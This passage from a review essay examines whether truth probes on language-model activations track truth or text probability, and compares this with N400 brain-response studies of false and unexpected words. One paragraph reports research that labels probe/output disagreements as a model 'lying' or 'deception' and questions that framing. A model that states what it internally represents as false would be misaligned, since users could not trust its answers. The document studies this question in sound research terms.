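The middle column is the better test of whether the original probes relied on probability. A probe trained on the new statements could gain some accuracy by learning the opposite cue, that false statements are slightly more probable than true ones.

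Matching hardly affected the results for cities, so probability can't be the main reason why probes classify those statements correctly. For animals, matching removed most of the probes' advantage over guessing. The new animal set has only 116 statements, so the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points, and an accuracy of .58 is barely distinguishable from guessing. The results for OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta, were weaker. At its layer 16, probes trained on the old training set labelled only 38 per cent of the matched animal statements correctly. A probe that followed probability would score this low if the false statements were more probable, but one low figure among a hundred may also be due to chance.

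The published average is .83 on random falsehoods, and the averages on matched falsehoods are .74 and .77. The first figure covers six topics and the other two cover five, because Servedio and colleagues left scientific facts out of the matched set. ChatGPT had written those statements, and there was no table of alternatives. The average on random falsehoods for the five shared topics is also .83, so matching lowered the average by six to nine percentage points.

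Some of the lost accuracy may arise because matched falsehoods are harder to recognise as false, rather than because probes followed probability. A model that represents zebras as unable to fly may have learned nothing that rules out a subtler error about them. The perplexity filter was meant to prevent this, but Servedio and colleagues found that models gave some endings low perplexity whatever the subject was. A true statement can therefore pass the filter because its ending is common, even if the model has not learned the fact.

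### Answers the model wrote itself

Servedio and colleagues also tested probes on text that the model had produced. They asked each model questions from part of TriviaQA, a collection from quiz websites. They asked every question ten times and had GPT-4o mini compare the answers with the correct one. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so the right and wrong answers were all ones that the model readily gives.

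The probes trained on these answers did little better than chance, with average accuracy of .56 to .59 for Llama 2 and .56 to .58 for OPT, depending on the layer. Adjusting the cut-off did not help, and two other question sets gave similar results.

Servedio and colleagues assume that a model that answers correctly half the time has the knowledge but sometimes hallucinates. But a model that guesses between two candidates would produce the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Its activations would then contain little information about which answer is right, and even a perfect truth probe would fail. The result counts against using such probes to catch errors, but it does not show that the successful probes had been detecting text probability rather than truth.

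Model-written text alone doesn't explain the difficulty either. When the researchers repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on 245 statements that OPT had written, probes on the last layer had an AUROC of .77. Those statements were continuations of true sentences and had not been selected for inconsistency in the model's responses to them.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, also related perplexity to probe performance, but their question was whether models still separate true from false statements when the wording is unlike anything in the training text. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to the statements, put them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negated them or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered dataset.

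They used the average perplexity of a dataset to measure how unfamiliar its wording was, but in the studies of truth and probability, the difference in perplexity between true and false statements within a dataset matters more. Suppose true statements have a perplexity of 10 and false ones 20, and typing errors raise these to 100 and 200. The average increases tenfold, but the false statements still have twice the perplexity of the true ones, so a probe could use this difference equally well with or without the typing errors.

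On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least .96 for the original versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but the AUROC fell as typing errors, punctuation and strange word order raised perplexity. The same happened on three sets of exam and quiz questions and, to varying degrees, in all the model families. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model compared, had the steepest decline. Translation reduced the AUROC even more than these changes did but hardly changed the perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't fully explain the decline.

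These results show that the truth signal is weaker in oddly worded text, but not that it is a probability signal. Like a person, a model that can't interpret a garbled sentence won't be able to determine whether it is true.

Negation did not raise perplexity or reduce the AUROC of the neural-network probes. This agrees with what Poulis and colleagues found for probes trained on negated city statements.

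### Comparing probes with the model's own probabilities

Another control compares the probe with the model's output probabilities. If the probe only captures information already in those probabilities, it should not identify true statements better than they do.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made this comparison for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They trained linear probes on the last layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J.

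| Questions | Model's output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

"Output" means different things in different rows. For SciQ, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, so the result is about text probability. For BoolQ and CREAK, they compared the probabilities of the words "true" and "false", which measure the model's verdict on a claim. The large gap on CREAK therefore does not show that the probe found something beyond the probability of the claim itself. The gap may only show that the prompt was a poor way to get a verdict, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts probably exist.

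On SciQ, the probe beat the answer probabilities by 4.5 points, and a weighted average of the two did better still:

*p*(combined) = λ · *p*(probe) + (1 − λ) · *p*(output)

The improvement suggests that the probe and the output contain partly different information, though averaging two noisy versions of the same signal can also help. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its output outperformed the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK.

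Liu and colleagues also examined how confident the probe and the model's output were when they disagreed. Some researchers had described such disagreements as the model "lying". Liu and colleagues used the label "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and said that even these cases don't imply intention. They were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, the probe or the output had low confidence. The probe's advantage came largely from better calibration, meaning that its confidence was closer to how often it was right.

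Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter comparison. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured the share of pairs in which a method scored the right answer higher. This works like an AUROC within a single question, so a method can't do well just by recognising which questions are easy. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about facts such as a person's spouse or a book's author.

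The researchers compared a linear probe with three scores from the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. In all three models, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any of these scores. Its relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, with 57 per cent for Gemma 2 and 14 per cent for Llama 3.

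In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. The model gave these right answers a low probability, and the wrong answers included some that it produced readily, so a probe that followed text probability would have scored those wrong answers higher. However, the missing answers came from a database, so the probe may have responded to something about their form.

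A year later, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of a probe's advantage can disappear when the comparison uses the model's output more carefully. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained a single change that made them invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent, but a probe on its activations had an AUROC of .96.

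Before answering, the model computes logits for "YES" and "NO". The margin, which is the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit, was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered "YES". But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions. The table compares the AUROC of the margin, which requires no access to the activations, with that of the probe.

| Model | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
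| Qwen3-0.6B | .887 | .964 |
| Qwen3-4B | .979 | .989 |
| Qwen3-8B | .980 | .989 |

Raising the margin required for a "YES" increased the smallest model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In the larger models, the probe added only about one point to the AUROC. A probe can thus look far better than the model's answers even when the output logits contain nearly all of the same information.

The margin measures confidence in a claim, not the claim's probability as text. Villuri and colleagues tested the effect of plausibility separately by removing the premises. Without the premises, a probe can't determine whether a conclusion follows, but it can still detect that the conclusion is implausible. The AUROC fell only from .96 to .82, so much of the apparent detection of validity was detection of plausible conclusions. It fell much further, from .92 to .59, for invalid conclusions that used the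 same words with the roles exchanged. For conclusions made invalid by negation, a probe without the premises still reached .93.

In the next task, plausibility was no help. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged a statement about the final position, such as "the ant is at (−3, 2)". Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so a probe given only the final statement scored .50. With the moves included, a probe on the smallest model scored .70 for short paths, and the margin scored .59. For longer paths, both were close to chance. The probe on short paths must have used some result of the model's calculation. However, we may not learn much about memory for facts from logic and grid puzzles.

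The two recent studies differ partly in their tasks. The prompt contains everything the model needs to solve the logic problems, while Gekhman's questions require it to recall obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues also included a verdict among their output scores, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap they found.

The results of a probing study can depend as much on the baseline as on the task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations did little to improve predictions of which questions a model would get right when the baseline already included answer length, token probability and question difficulty. They did help to distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

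Grammar is a parallel case, because grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes predict grammaticality better than sentence probability does, and that the probes' scores are not strongly correlated with sentence probability. Models can therefore represent a property that is distinct from probability, even if the two usually go together.

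### Why next-word prediction might produce a truth signal

Developers train language models to predict text, so it isn't obvious why they would represent truth separately from probability. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that representing truth helps models predict what comes next. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

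The evidence from real text is weak. In about 2,900 news articles, annotators had labelled 2.1 per cent of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that two meetings did not take place would count as containing two false events.

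Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language to show that the idea could work. Each text has a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. Suppose ρ is .8 and there are 20 attributes. A model that has memorised every fact but ignores the first pair gives "Tokyo" a probability of .8 + .2/20 = .81. A model that also checks the first pair can predict better, giving "Tokyo" about .99 after "France Paris Japan" but .05 after "France Rome Japan".

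When there are many attributes, the average benefit of knowing whether a text is truthful approaches

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits for the second attribute. This is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.72 if 80 per cent are and 0.08 if 99 per cent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with a single layer can perform the check. In simplified form, "France" contributes the vector for its remembered attribute minus its own vector, and "Paris" contributes the vector for its remembered subject minus its own. For a true pair, the sum is

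(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

For "France Rome", the sum is (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), and nothing cancels, so false pairs leave a longer vector. The model then rescales its activations to a standard length. Because a true pair leaves a shorter vector, the rescaling makes the other components larger, including the one that favours "Tokyo", and the prediction becomes more confident. The rescaling also allows a linear probe to separate true from false texts.

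A version of the model that learned all its weights, trained on texts of which 99 per cent were true, memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps, at roughly the time when the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false first pair. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two stages.

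Llama 3 8B behaves in some ways as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct ending of the next sentence was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Marks and Tegmark's experience with likely and unlikely endings suggests checking whether adding a probability direction has the same effect.

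Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one of probably several, and it does not separate truth from agreement with the training text. In the artificial language, an attribute is "true" if it usually accompanies the subject in training, so a falsehood repeated more often than the truth would count as true. The cancellation compares the word that appeared with the word stored in the model, which is close to measuring surprise. The proposal explains how surprise at one word could leave a lasting signal that changes later predictions. Adding negated pairs to the language would show whether the signal can also follow truth, because after "France not Rome" the model would have to reverse the result of the comparison to predict the next attribute well.

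## World-knowledge violations in brain-response studies

People learn many facts from the same experience that teaches them which words to expect. A Dutch person who has seen yellow trains since childhood knows that Dutch trains are yellow, and also expects the word "yellow" in a sentence about their colour. In 2004, Hagoort and colleagues used such facts to find out how soon readers use their world knowledge.

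### Yellow, white and sour trains

Participants read sentences in three versions. "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded" is true. With "white" instead of "yellow", it becomes a world-knowledge violation, a sentence that makes sense but is false. With "sour", it becomes a semantic violation, a sentence whose words don't combine sensibly, because trains can't be sour.

Hagoort and colleagues tested the theory that readers first work out what a sentence means and only then compare it with what they know. (This is different from the two-step account of negation.) If the theory is right, readers should have difficulty with "sour" while they are still working out the meaning, and with "white" only later.

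The 30 participants read 40 sentences of each kind, with a new word every 600 ms. The N400 was larger for "white" than for "yellow" (*F* = 27.4), and slightly larger still for "sour" (*F* = 73.0 compared with "yellow"). Both effects began about 300 ms after the word appeared and had the same distribution over the scalp.

The researchers also measured rhythms in the EEG. Theta activity, at 4 to 7 cycles per second, increased after all three words, with the largest increase after "sour". Gamma activity, at roughly 30 to 70 cycles per second, increased only after "white". In a further experiment, they used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which locates brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Both violations increased activity in the same part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to processing meaning.

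Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers use word meanings and world knowledge at the same time, and that discovering a sentence is untrue takes no longer than detecting that it is nonsensical. The timing is good evidence that world knowledge affects the N400, but much weaker evidence that readers had discovered by then that the sentence was untrue.

The true word in these sentences was also the familiar one. Hagoort and colleagues gave no cloze values in their main text, but Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort (2007), in *The interaction of discourse context and world knowledge in online sentence comprehension*, measured them for similar Dutch sentences. The true words had an average cloze probability of .51, and nobody completed a sentence with a false one. This was partly because the researchers made sure that readers knew the facts by replacing any sentence that someone completed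 falsely or that too few people completed with the true word. Checking people's knowledge this way guarantees that the true word is the more predictable one.

If the N400 depends on how strongly the context has activated a word, a Dutch reader's knowledge of trains makes "yellow" easier to process before the word appears. The N400 can then be larger for "white" without the reader comparing "The Dutch trains are white" with the facts. This would also explain why the responses to "white" and "sour" have the same timing, since the context prepares the reader for neither word. The response to "white" may be slightly smaller because white is a colour and so is related to the expected word, "yellow".

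The gamma result is harder to attribute to predictability, because "sour" is at least as unexpected as "white" and did not produce the gamma increase. It also isn't a simple response to falsehood, unless one denies that "The Dutch trains are sour" is false. Hagoort and colleagues suggest that these rhythms reflect the kind of problem the reader has met. The gamma peak seemed to come after the N400 peak, and the increase was significant at eight of the 29 electrodes, so it provides little evidence about what drives the N400.

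### One adjective with four subjects

Some of the difference between the N400s for "yellow", "white" and "sour" could come from the words themselves. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016), in *Is there a difference between stripy journeys and stripy ladybirds?*, avoided this problem by keeping the adjective and changing the subject of the sentence. They used 40 German adjectives, each with four subjects, and added 180 true sentences so that participants would not come to expect violations.

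To measure predictability, they gave 12 other people the beginning of each sentence and asked for five adjectives that could complete it. A response counted as a hit if it included the critical adjective, which is a looser criterion than in an ordinary cloze test. The table gives the share of hits and compares the N400 in each condition with that in the true sentences. The comparisons are based on 30 participants, and an *F* above about 4.2 is significant.

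| Example | Type | Hits | *F* compared with true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras are stripy | True | 59.8% | – |
| Trousers are stripy | True of some | 19.8% | 6.13 |
| Ladybirds are stripy | World-knowledge violation | 0.2% | 8.81 |
| Journeys are stripy | Semantic violation | 0% | 32.30 |

The N400 was largest for journeys and smallest for zebras. It was also significantly larger for journeys than for ladybirds (*F* = 14.59), although neither sentence is true and the completion test showed practically no difference in predictability. The test may have been too coarse to detect a difference. A ladybird has a pattern, so "stripy" is close to the expected word "dotted", while nothing about a journey suggests a pattern.

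N400 responses to the sentences about trousers and ladybirds did not differ significantly (*F* below 1). If the N400 responded to falsehood, the false sentence about ladybirds should have produced the larger response. But "Trousers are stripy" is not clearly true, since it sounds like a claim about trousers in general. The sentence about trousers was also more predictable, by about 20 percentage points, so the lack of a significant difference counts slightly against both explanations. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

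Dudschig and colleagues also re-examined the timing of the N400. The usual measures of when it begins and peaks showed no difference between the two violations, but the wave crossed a fixed level of 2 microvolts earlier for the semantic violation. They advise caution about this result because it conflicts with the usual measures and because researchers do not fully understand which processes the start and peak of the N400 reflect. They regard the order in which readers use word meaning and world knowledge as an open question.

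They also proposed adding "not" to such sentences, as Dudschig, Mackenzie and colleagues later did. The N400 was still larger for the true sentence "Ladybirds are not stripy" than for the false sentence "Zebras are not stripy." So for short sentences without a context, a larger N400 after a world-knowledge violation does not show that the brain has responded to a falsehood.

### Canals and roundabouts in Venice

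A story can change which word people expect without changing the facts. Hald and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The city Venice has very many canals and beautiful buildings" and the same sentence with "roundabouts" in place of "canals". Before each sentence, participants heard one of two short stories. One described tourists who love the gondolas of a city surrounded by water. The other described growing numbers of cyclists in Venice and a decision to replace traffic lights with road layouts that ease the flow of traffic.

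The same sentences followed both stories, and the researchers matched the true and false words for frequency. To avoid simply priming the critical words, they kept those words and any closely related ones out of the stories. Sixteen new people completed the sentences after reading the stories. The EEG results come from another 16 people, who remained after the researchers excluded 11 because of interference or technical problems. A lower voltage in the table means a larger N400.

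| Story | Critical word | Share of completions | Mean voltage (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists | canals | .85 | 3.01 |
| Tourists | roundabouts | .01 | 0.12 |
| Cyclists | canals | .28 | 2.18 |
| Cyclists | roundabouts | .58 | 1.76 |

After the story about tourists, "roundabouts" produced a much larger N400 than "canals". After the story about cyclists, the N400s to the two words did not differ significantly (*p* = .416). Hald and colleagues concluded that the story and the reader's knowledge both influence the response and that neither overrides the other.

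The response to "canals" is particularly useful for separating truth from predictability because the sentence about canals is true after either story. The story about cyclists may make "roundabouts" true within the story, but it gives no reason to think that the canals have disappeared. "Canals" still produced a larger N400 after the story about cyclists (*p* = .046), where fewer people expected it, and truth can't explain this difference.

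Predictability as measured by the completions does not explain everything either. After the story about cyclists, "roundabouts" was twice as common a completion as "canals", but its N400 was no smaller. The slope of 2.22 microvolts from the nine British laboratories allows a rough calculation:

- After the story about tourists, it predicts an advantage for "canals" of .85 − .01 = .84 times 2.22, or about 1.9 microvolts. The observed advantage was 2.9.
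- After the story about cyclists, it predicts an advantage for "roundabouts" of .58 − .28 = .30 times 2.22, or about 0.7 microvolts. Instead, "canals" had an advantage of 0.4.

In both cases the response to "canals" was about 1 microvolt better than predicted. This constant difference could reflect the real-world fact, or only word association, since "Venice" appears in the critical sentence and is strongly associated with canals whatever the story. The predictions are also uncertain. The completion figures include words similar in meaning to the critical word. After the story about cyclists, people gave the exact false word for only 91 of the 160 sentences, so .58 overstates how predictable words like "roundabouts" were. The slope came from English readers at other laboratories and may not apply to 16 Dutch readers.

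### The peanut in love

Some stories can even make impossible events seem natural. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum tested whether a story could remove the N400 to a semantic violation. They used violations of animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, which many theorists regard as a basic part of word meaning. According to a two-step theory, a sentence in which someone consoles a yacht should cause difficulty at first, whatever came before it.

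In the first experiment, 24 Dutch listeners with usable recordings heard stories about a psychotherapist whose client was either a sailor or a yacht. "Yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence (*F* = 5.82), but no difference was detectable in the third or fifth. Repetition may explain this, because listeners had heard the word several times by then. In the third sentence, though, the verb before the noun ("consoled") still produced a somewhat larger N400 in the yacht stories, which suggests that listeners had recognized that the yacht was about to be consoled and had not fully adjusted to the idea.

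The second experiment used critical words that had not appeared earlier in the story. In one story, a woman sees a dancing peanut with a big smile, who is singing about a girl he has just met. In the fifth sentence, the peanut is described as either "salted" or "in love". The two versions of each of the 60 stories were identical up to that point, and the two sets of critical words had nearly the same average duration and frequency. In the 42 listeners, words like "salted" produced a larger N400 than words like "in love" (*F* = 27.14), although "salted" is the ordinary way to describe a peanut.

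The story made "in love" close to certain, so truth within the story and predictability both favoured it. Nieuwland and Van Berkum reported no cloze test that could separate the two. But nothing in the story made "salted" false, since a singing peanut could also be salted, as real peanuts often are. Listeners therefore had little reason to judge "salted" untrue and no reason to expect it, so the larger response to it fits an effect of predictability better than an effect of truth.

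The result shows that the fantasy outweighed ordinary knowledge, but not that ordinary knowledge had no effect. Listeners heard the critical sentences only at the end of a story, with no neutral story for comparison, so ordinary knowledge might still have reduced the advantage of "in love".

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, used language models to test whether the stories had changed how predictable the critical words were. They gave six Dutch models the text up to the critical word, once with the full story and once with only the last sentence. Without the story, words like "salted" were more predictable than words like "in love" in all six models. With the story, this clearly reversed in the two GPT-2 models, as it had in human listeners. In the other four, the ordinary words lost their advantage, but the unusual words did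 not become significantly more predictable than the ordinary ones.

Nieuwland and Van Berkum favoured the explanation that listeners build a mental representation of the events in which the peanut has human properties. Michaelov and colleagues argue that such a representation may not be necessary, because models trained only on text can produce the same reversal. Their result shows that text contains enough information to make "in love" the expected word. It is weaker evidence about how listeners come to expect it, because a language model may also build some representation of a peanut with feelings.

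Van Berkum, in *Understanding Sentences in Context*, describes two further results that are hard to explain if the N400 detects falsehood. In the first, listeners heard sentences in voices that did or did not suit the speaker's claim. "Olives" in "I like olives" produced a larger N400 in a young child's voice than in a more suitable one. The listeners did not know the speaker, so they could find the claim surprising but could not know it was false. In the second, a story about a plane crash mentioned in passing that people had buried the survivors. Survivors are by definition alive, but the word "survivors" produced no larger N400, apparently because it fit the topic.

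### If the real world had been different

A counterfactual sentence describes what would have happened if something false had been true. It can reverse the truth of a statement, much as "not" does, which allows another version of the four-cell design. Nieuwland and Martin (2012), in *If the real world were irrelevant, so to speak*, wrote Spanish sentences that began "If NASA had not developed its Apollo Project" or "Because NASA developed its Apollo Project" and then named the first country to land on the moon. "Russia" is the natural answer after the first opening, and "America" is right after the second.

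The researchers measured truth by asking people to rate sentences from 1 (false) to 7 (true). They kept the words that made the sentences true about equally predictable in the two kinds of sentence.

| Beginning | Critical word | Mean truth rating | Mean cloze probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| If NASA had not… | Russia | 5.62 | .68 |
| If NASA had not… | America | 1.68 | not reported |
| Because NASA… | America | 5.50 | .65 |
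| Because NASA… | Russia | 1.55 | not reported |

In the 27 participants analysed, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, and the difference was nearly the same in counterfactual and real-world sentences (*F* below 1 for the interaction). The real-world fact therefore had no detectable influence of its own. "America" has strong links to NASA, Apollo and the moon, but they did not make the word easier to process in a counterfactual sentence where "Russia" was the true answer.

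Nieuwland and Martin describe the result as an effect of truth, which they expect whenever the context is constraining enough. Their design separates truth from real-world fact and from association, but not from predictability. As in Nieuwland's experiment with "most" and "few", the true words matched each other in cloze probability but did not match the false words. If the false words had a cloze probability near 0, the British slope predicts a difference of .68 × 2.22, or about 1.5 microvolts. The observed difference, averaged over all electrodes and both kinds of sentence, was 1.8 microvolts between 300 and 400 ms and 1.7 in the next 100 ms. Predictability alone could therefore account for most of the observed difference.

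An earlier experiment by Ferguson and colleagues found that real-world knowledge did interfere. After a premise such as "If cats were not carnivores", readers still showed a larger N400 when they read about families feeding their cat carrots. Nieuwland and Martin point out that a cat that doesn't eat meat need not eat carrots. The premise makes fish a poor choice without making carrots a likely one, so the association between cats and fish can still dominate. In plausibility ratings that Ferguson later supplied, continuations that fitted the premise scored 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for ordinary real-world continuations. The results of the two experiments seem to differ in much the same way as those for licensed and unlicensed negation.

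Even an absurd premise can keep a false statement from producing a large N400 if the premise has an obvious consequence. Nieuwland found that in sentences about dogs with gills, the idea of Dobermans breathing under water produced about the same response as a true statement about fish. Without the premise, it produced a large N400. The premise changes both what is true in the imagined world and what a reader will expect.

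Kulakova, Freunberger and Roehm (2014), in *Marking the counterfactual*, used German sentences in which only the grammar showed whether the premise was contrary to fact. "If the dice were rigged" leaves open whether they were, while "If the dice had been rigged" implies that they were not. The German verbs, "waren" and "wären", differ only in the two dots over the vowel. Each sentence ended with the conclusion that the game was, or would have been, fair or unfair.

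Rigged dice make a game unfair, so "unfair" was the true ending for the imagined situation with either verb. But "had been" also let readers infer that the real dice were honest and the real game was presumably fair. If that inference had influenced the N400, "fair" should have been easier to process after "had been". Kulakova and colleagues found a larger N400 for false endings, and the choice of verb did not detectably alter it. However, they tested only 16 people, who also judged the acceptability of every sentence. They did not report cloze values for the endings, and "rigged" makes "unfair" predictable as well as true.

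Their main interest was the response to the verb itself. Between 450 and 600 ms, "wären" produced a more negative voltage than "waren" over the front of the head, where the N400 is usually weak. They attribute this to readers registering that the premise is contrary to fact. The difference is unlikely to reflect surprise, because people had produced "wären" more often than "waren" in a completion test. The brain may therefore register that something is not the case without a change in the N400. However, the response could also reflect the extra work of interpreting an unusual verb form.

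In all of these experiments, the word that made the sentence true or false came after the premise. Kang and Coulson (2026), in *When does truth matter*, also varied a word within the premise and measured the response to it. Twenty English speakers read beginnings such as "Since chess is a game of" and "If chess were a game of", followed by "strategy" or "chance". After the second beginning, "chance" is the more sensible choice, because the grammar marks the premise as contrary to fact and chess is a game of strategy. This premise also makes no claim that could be false.

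"Chance" nevertheless produced a larger N400 than "strategy", and there was no sign that "if" and "were" altered the effect. People who completed the sentences had also preferred words like "strategy", though less strongly in the counterfactual versions. The N400 thus matched both what readers expected and the ordinary association between chess and strategy, in a sentence where truth could not have caused the effect.

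The N400 difference was no longer reliable at the end of the sentence, which credited chess masters with impressive "skills" or "luck". Kang and Coulson think readers had by then accepted the imagined situation and relied less on real-world facts. Their explanation fits the moon landing and dancing peanut results. But the difference was not quite significant in the ordinary "since" sentences either, so a larger experiment would be needed to show that the counterfactual premise was responsible.

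## Plausible falsehoods and misleading contexts in probing studies

Nobody would believe most of the false statements in probing datasets, such as "Paris is in Australia." Language models also process falsehoods that are plausible, that many people have believed or that are requested in a prompt. These are more useful for separating truth from predictability because a reader can expect them, just as readers expected "in love" in the story about the dancing peanut.

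### Impossible and unlikely events

A model's output probabilities already separate some implausible sentences from plausible ones. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT) on pairs of sentences, and counted how often the more plausible sentence had the higher log-probability.

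| Less plausible sentence | Kind of event | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | Impossible, roles swapped | .93 to .97 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | Unlikely, roles swapped | .71 to .82 |
| The actor won the battle | Unlikely, different object | .91 to .93 |

Swapping the roles keeps the words the same, so the models could not rely on which words go together. They could still assign a low probability to the laptop as a buyer, because lifeless things rarely appear as the subject of "bought". But they did nearly as well on the sentence about the actor and the battle, which describes a possible event. Accuracy therefore depended on how the researchers had built the sentences as well as on whether the event was possible. The researchers compared impossible and unlikely events with plausible ones but not with each other, so the results don't show whether the models assign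 lower probability to impossible events than to unlikely ones.

Asking the models directly was less reliable than comparing log-probabilities. With one prompt, the instruction-trained Mistral picked the more plausible sentence in 84 per cent of the unlikely role swaps, compared with 73 per cent using its log-probabilities, but Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any prompt.

If a dataset's false statements all describe impossible events, a probe that followed probability would seem to detect truth almost perfectly. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 4B to separate coherent statements from contradictions (such as a figure that is both a square and a circle), paradoxes and open puzzles. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of .79, compared with at most .54 for classifiers that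 used only length or wording. But the study had only 85 prompts, and every coherent statement was a control written to accompany an incoherent one. It did not include ordinary falsehoods, so it can't show whether the model represents impossibility separately from falsehood.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

An argument can be logically valid and still have a false conclusion. If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats (assuming canines exist). *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and models judge the validity of arguments more accurately when the content supports the logic.

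*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) looks for the source of this bias in the activations of ten models. The paper calls a conclusion "plausible" if it is true in the real world, so the study is really about validity and truth. The table gives the percentage of correct validity judgments by Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without written reasoning.

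| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid | 67.5 | 98.0 |

The content effect is the average advantage when truth and validity agree. Here it is [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] / 2, or about 35 percentage points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to about 10 points.

The researchers then computed two difference-in-means directions at each layer, one between arguments the model classified as valid and invalid, and one between statements it classified as true and false. In the layers where these directions could control the model's answers, their average cosine similarity was .48 to .64 for the two main models. The validity direction was much less similar to directions for harmless requests and for relations between categories (−.17 to .13). Adding or subtracting the truth direction could also reverse the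 model's classification of an argument as valid or invalid, and adding or subtracting the validity direction could reverse its classification of a statement as true or false.

A truth probe may therefore score a false conclusion higher because it follows from the premises. But the activations came from the position just before the model's answer, and the labels were the model's own answers, so the directions may partly reflect the answer it was about to give. The overlap also can't explain the whole bias, because written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity.

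Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the bias by adding the difference between the average activations in the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 35 to 7 points, while accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true. The researchers suspect that validity and truth overlap in the model because valid arguments in training text usually have true premises.

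### Falsehoods that people once believed

Old scientific errors make good test material because many people sincerely asserted them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used a language model to generate statements for 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. Each persona had 120 falsehoods that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the person would have rejected, on matched topics.

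The researchers trained a truth probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. Statements that were true and accepted in the persona's time scored 0.41 on average. Falsehoods believed at that time averaged −1.10 and those rejected averaged −0.97, so past belief did not raise a falsehood's score. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

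The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular too. Ordinary cosine similarity also ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a weighted version:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** · **b**ᵀΣ**b**)

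where **a** and **b** are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations vary along two independent axes, with variances of 9 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = .8, so they would rank most statements in a similar order. In Ying's experiments, the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, and the ordinary one explained 56 per cent.

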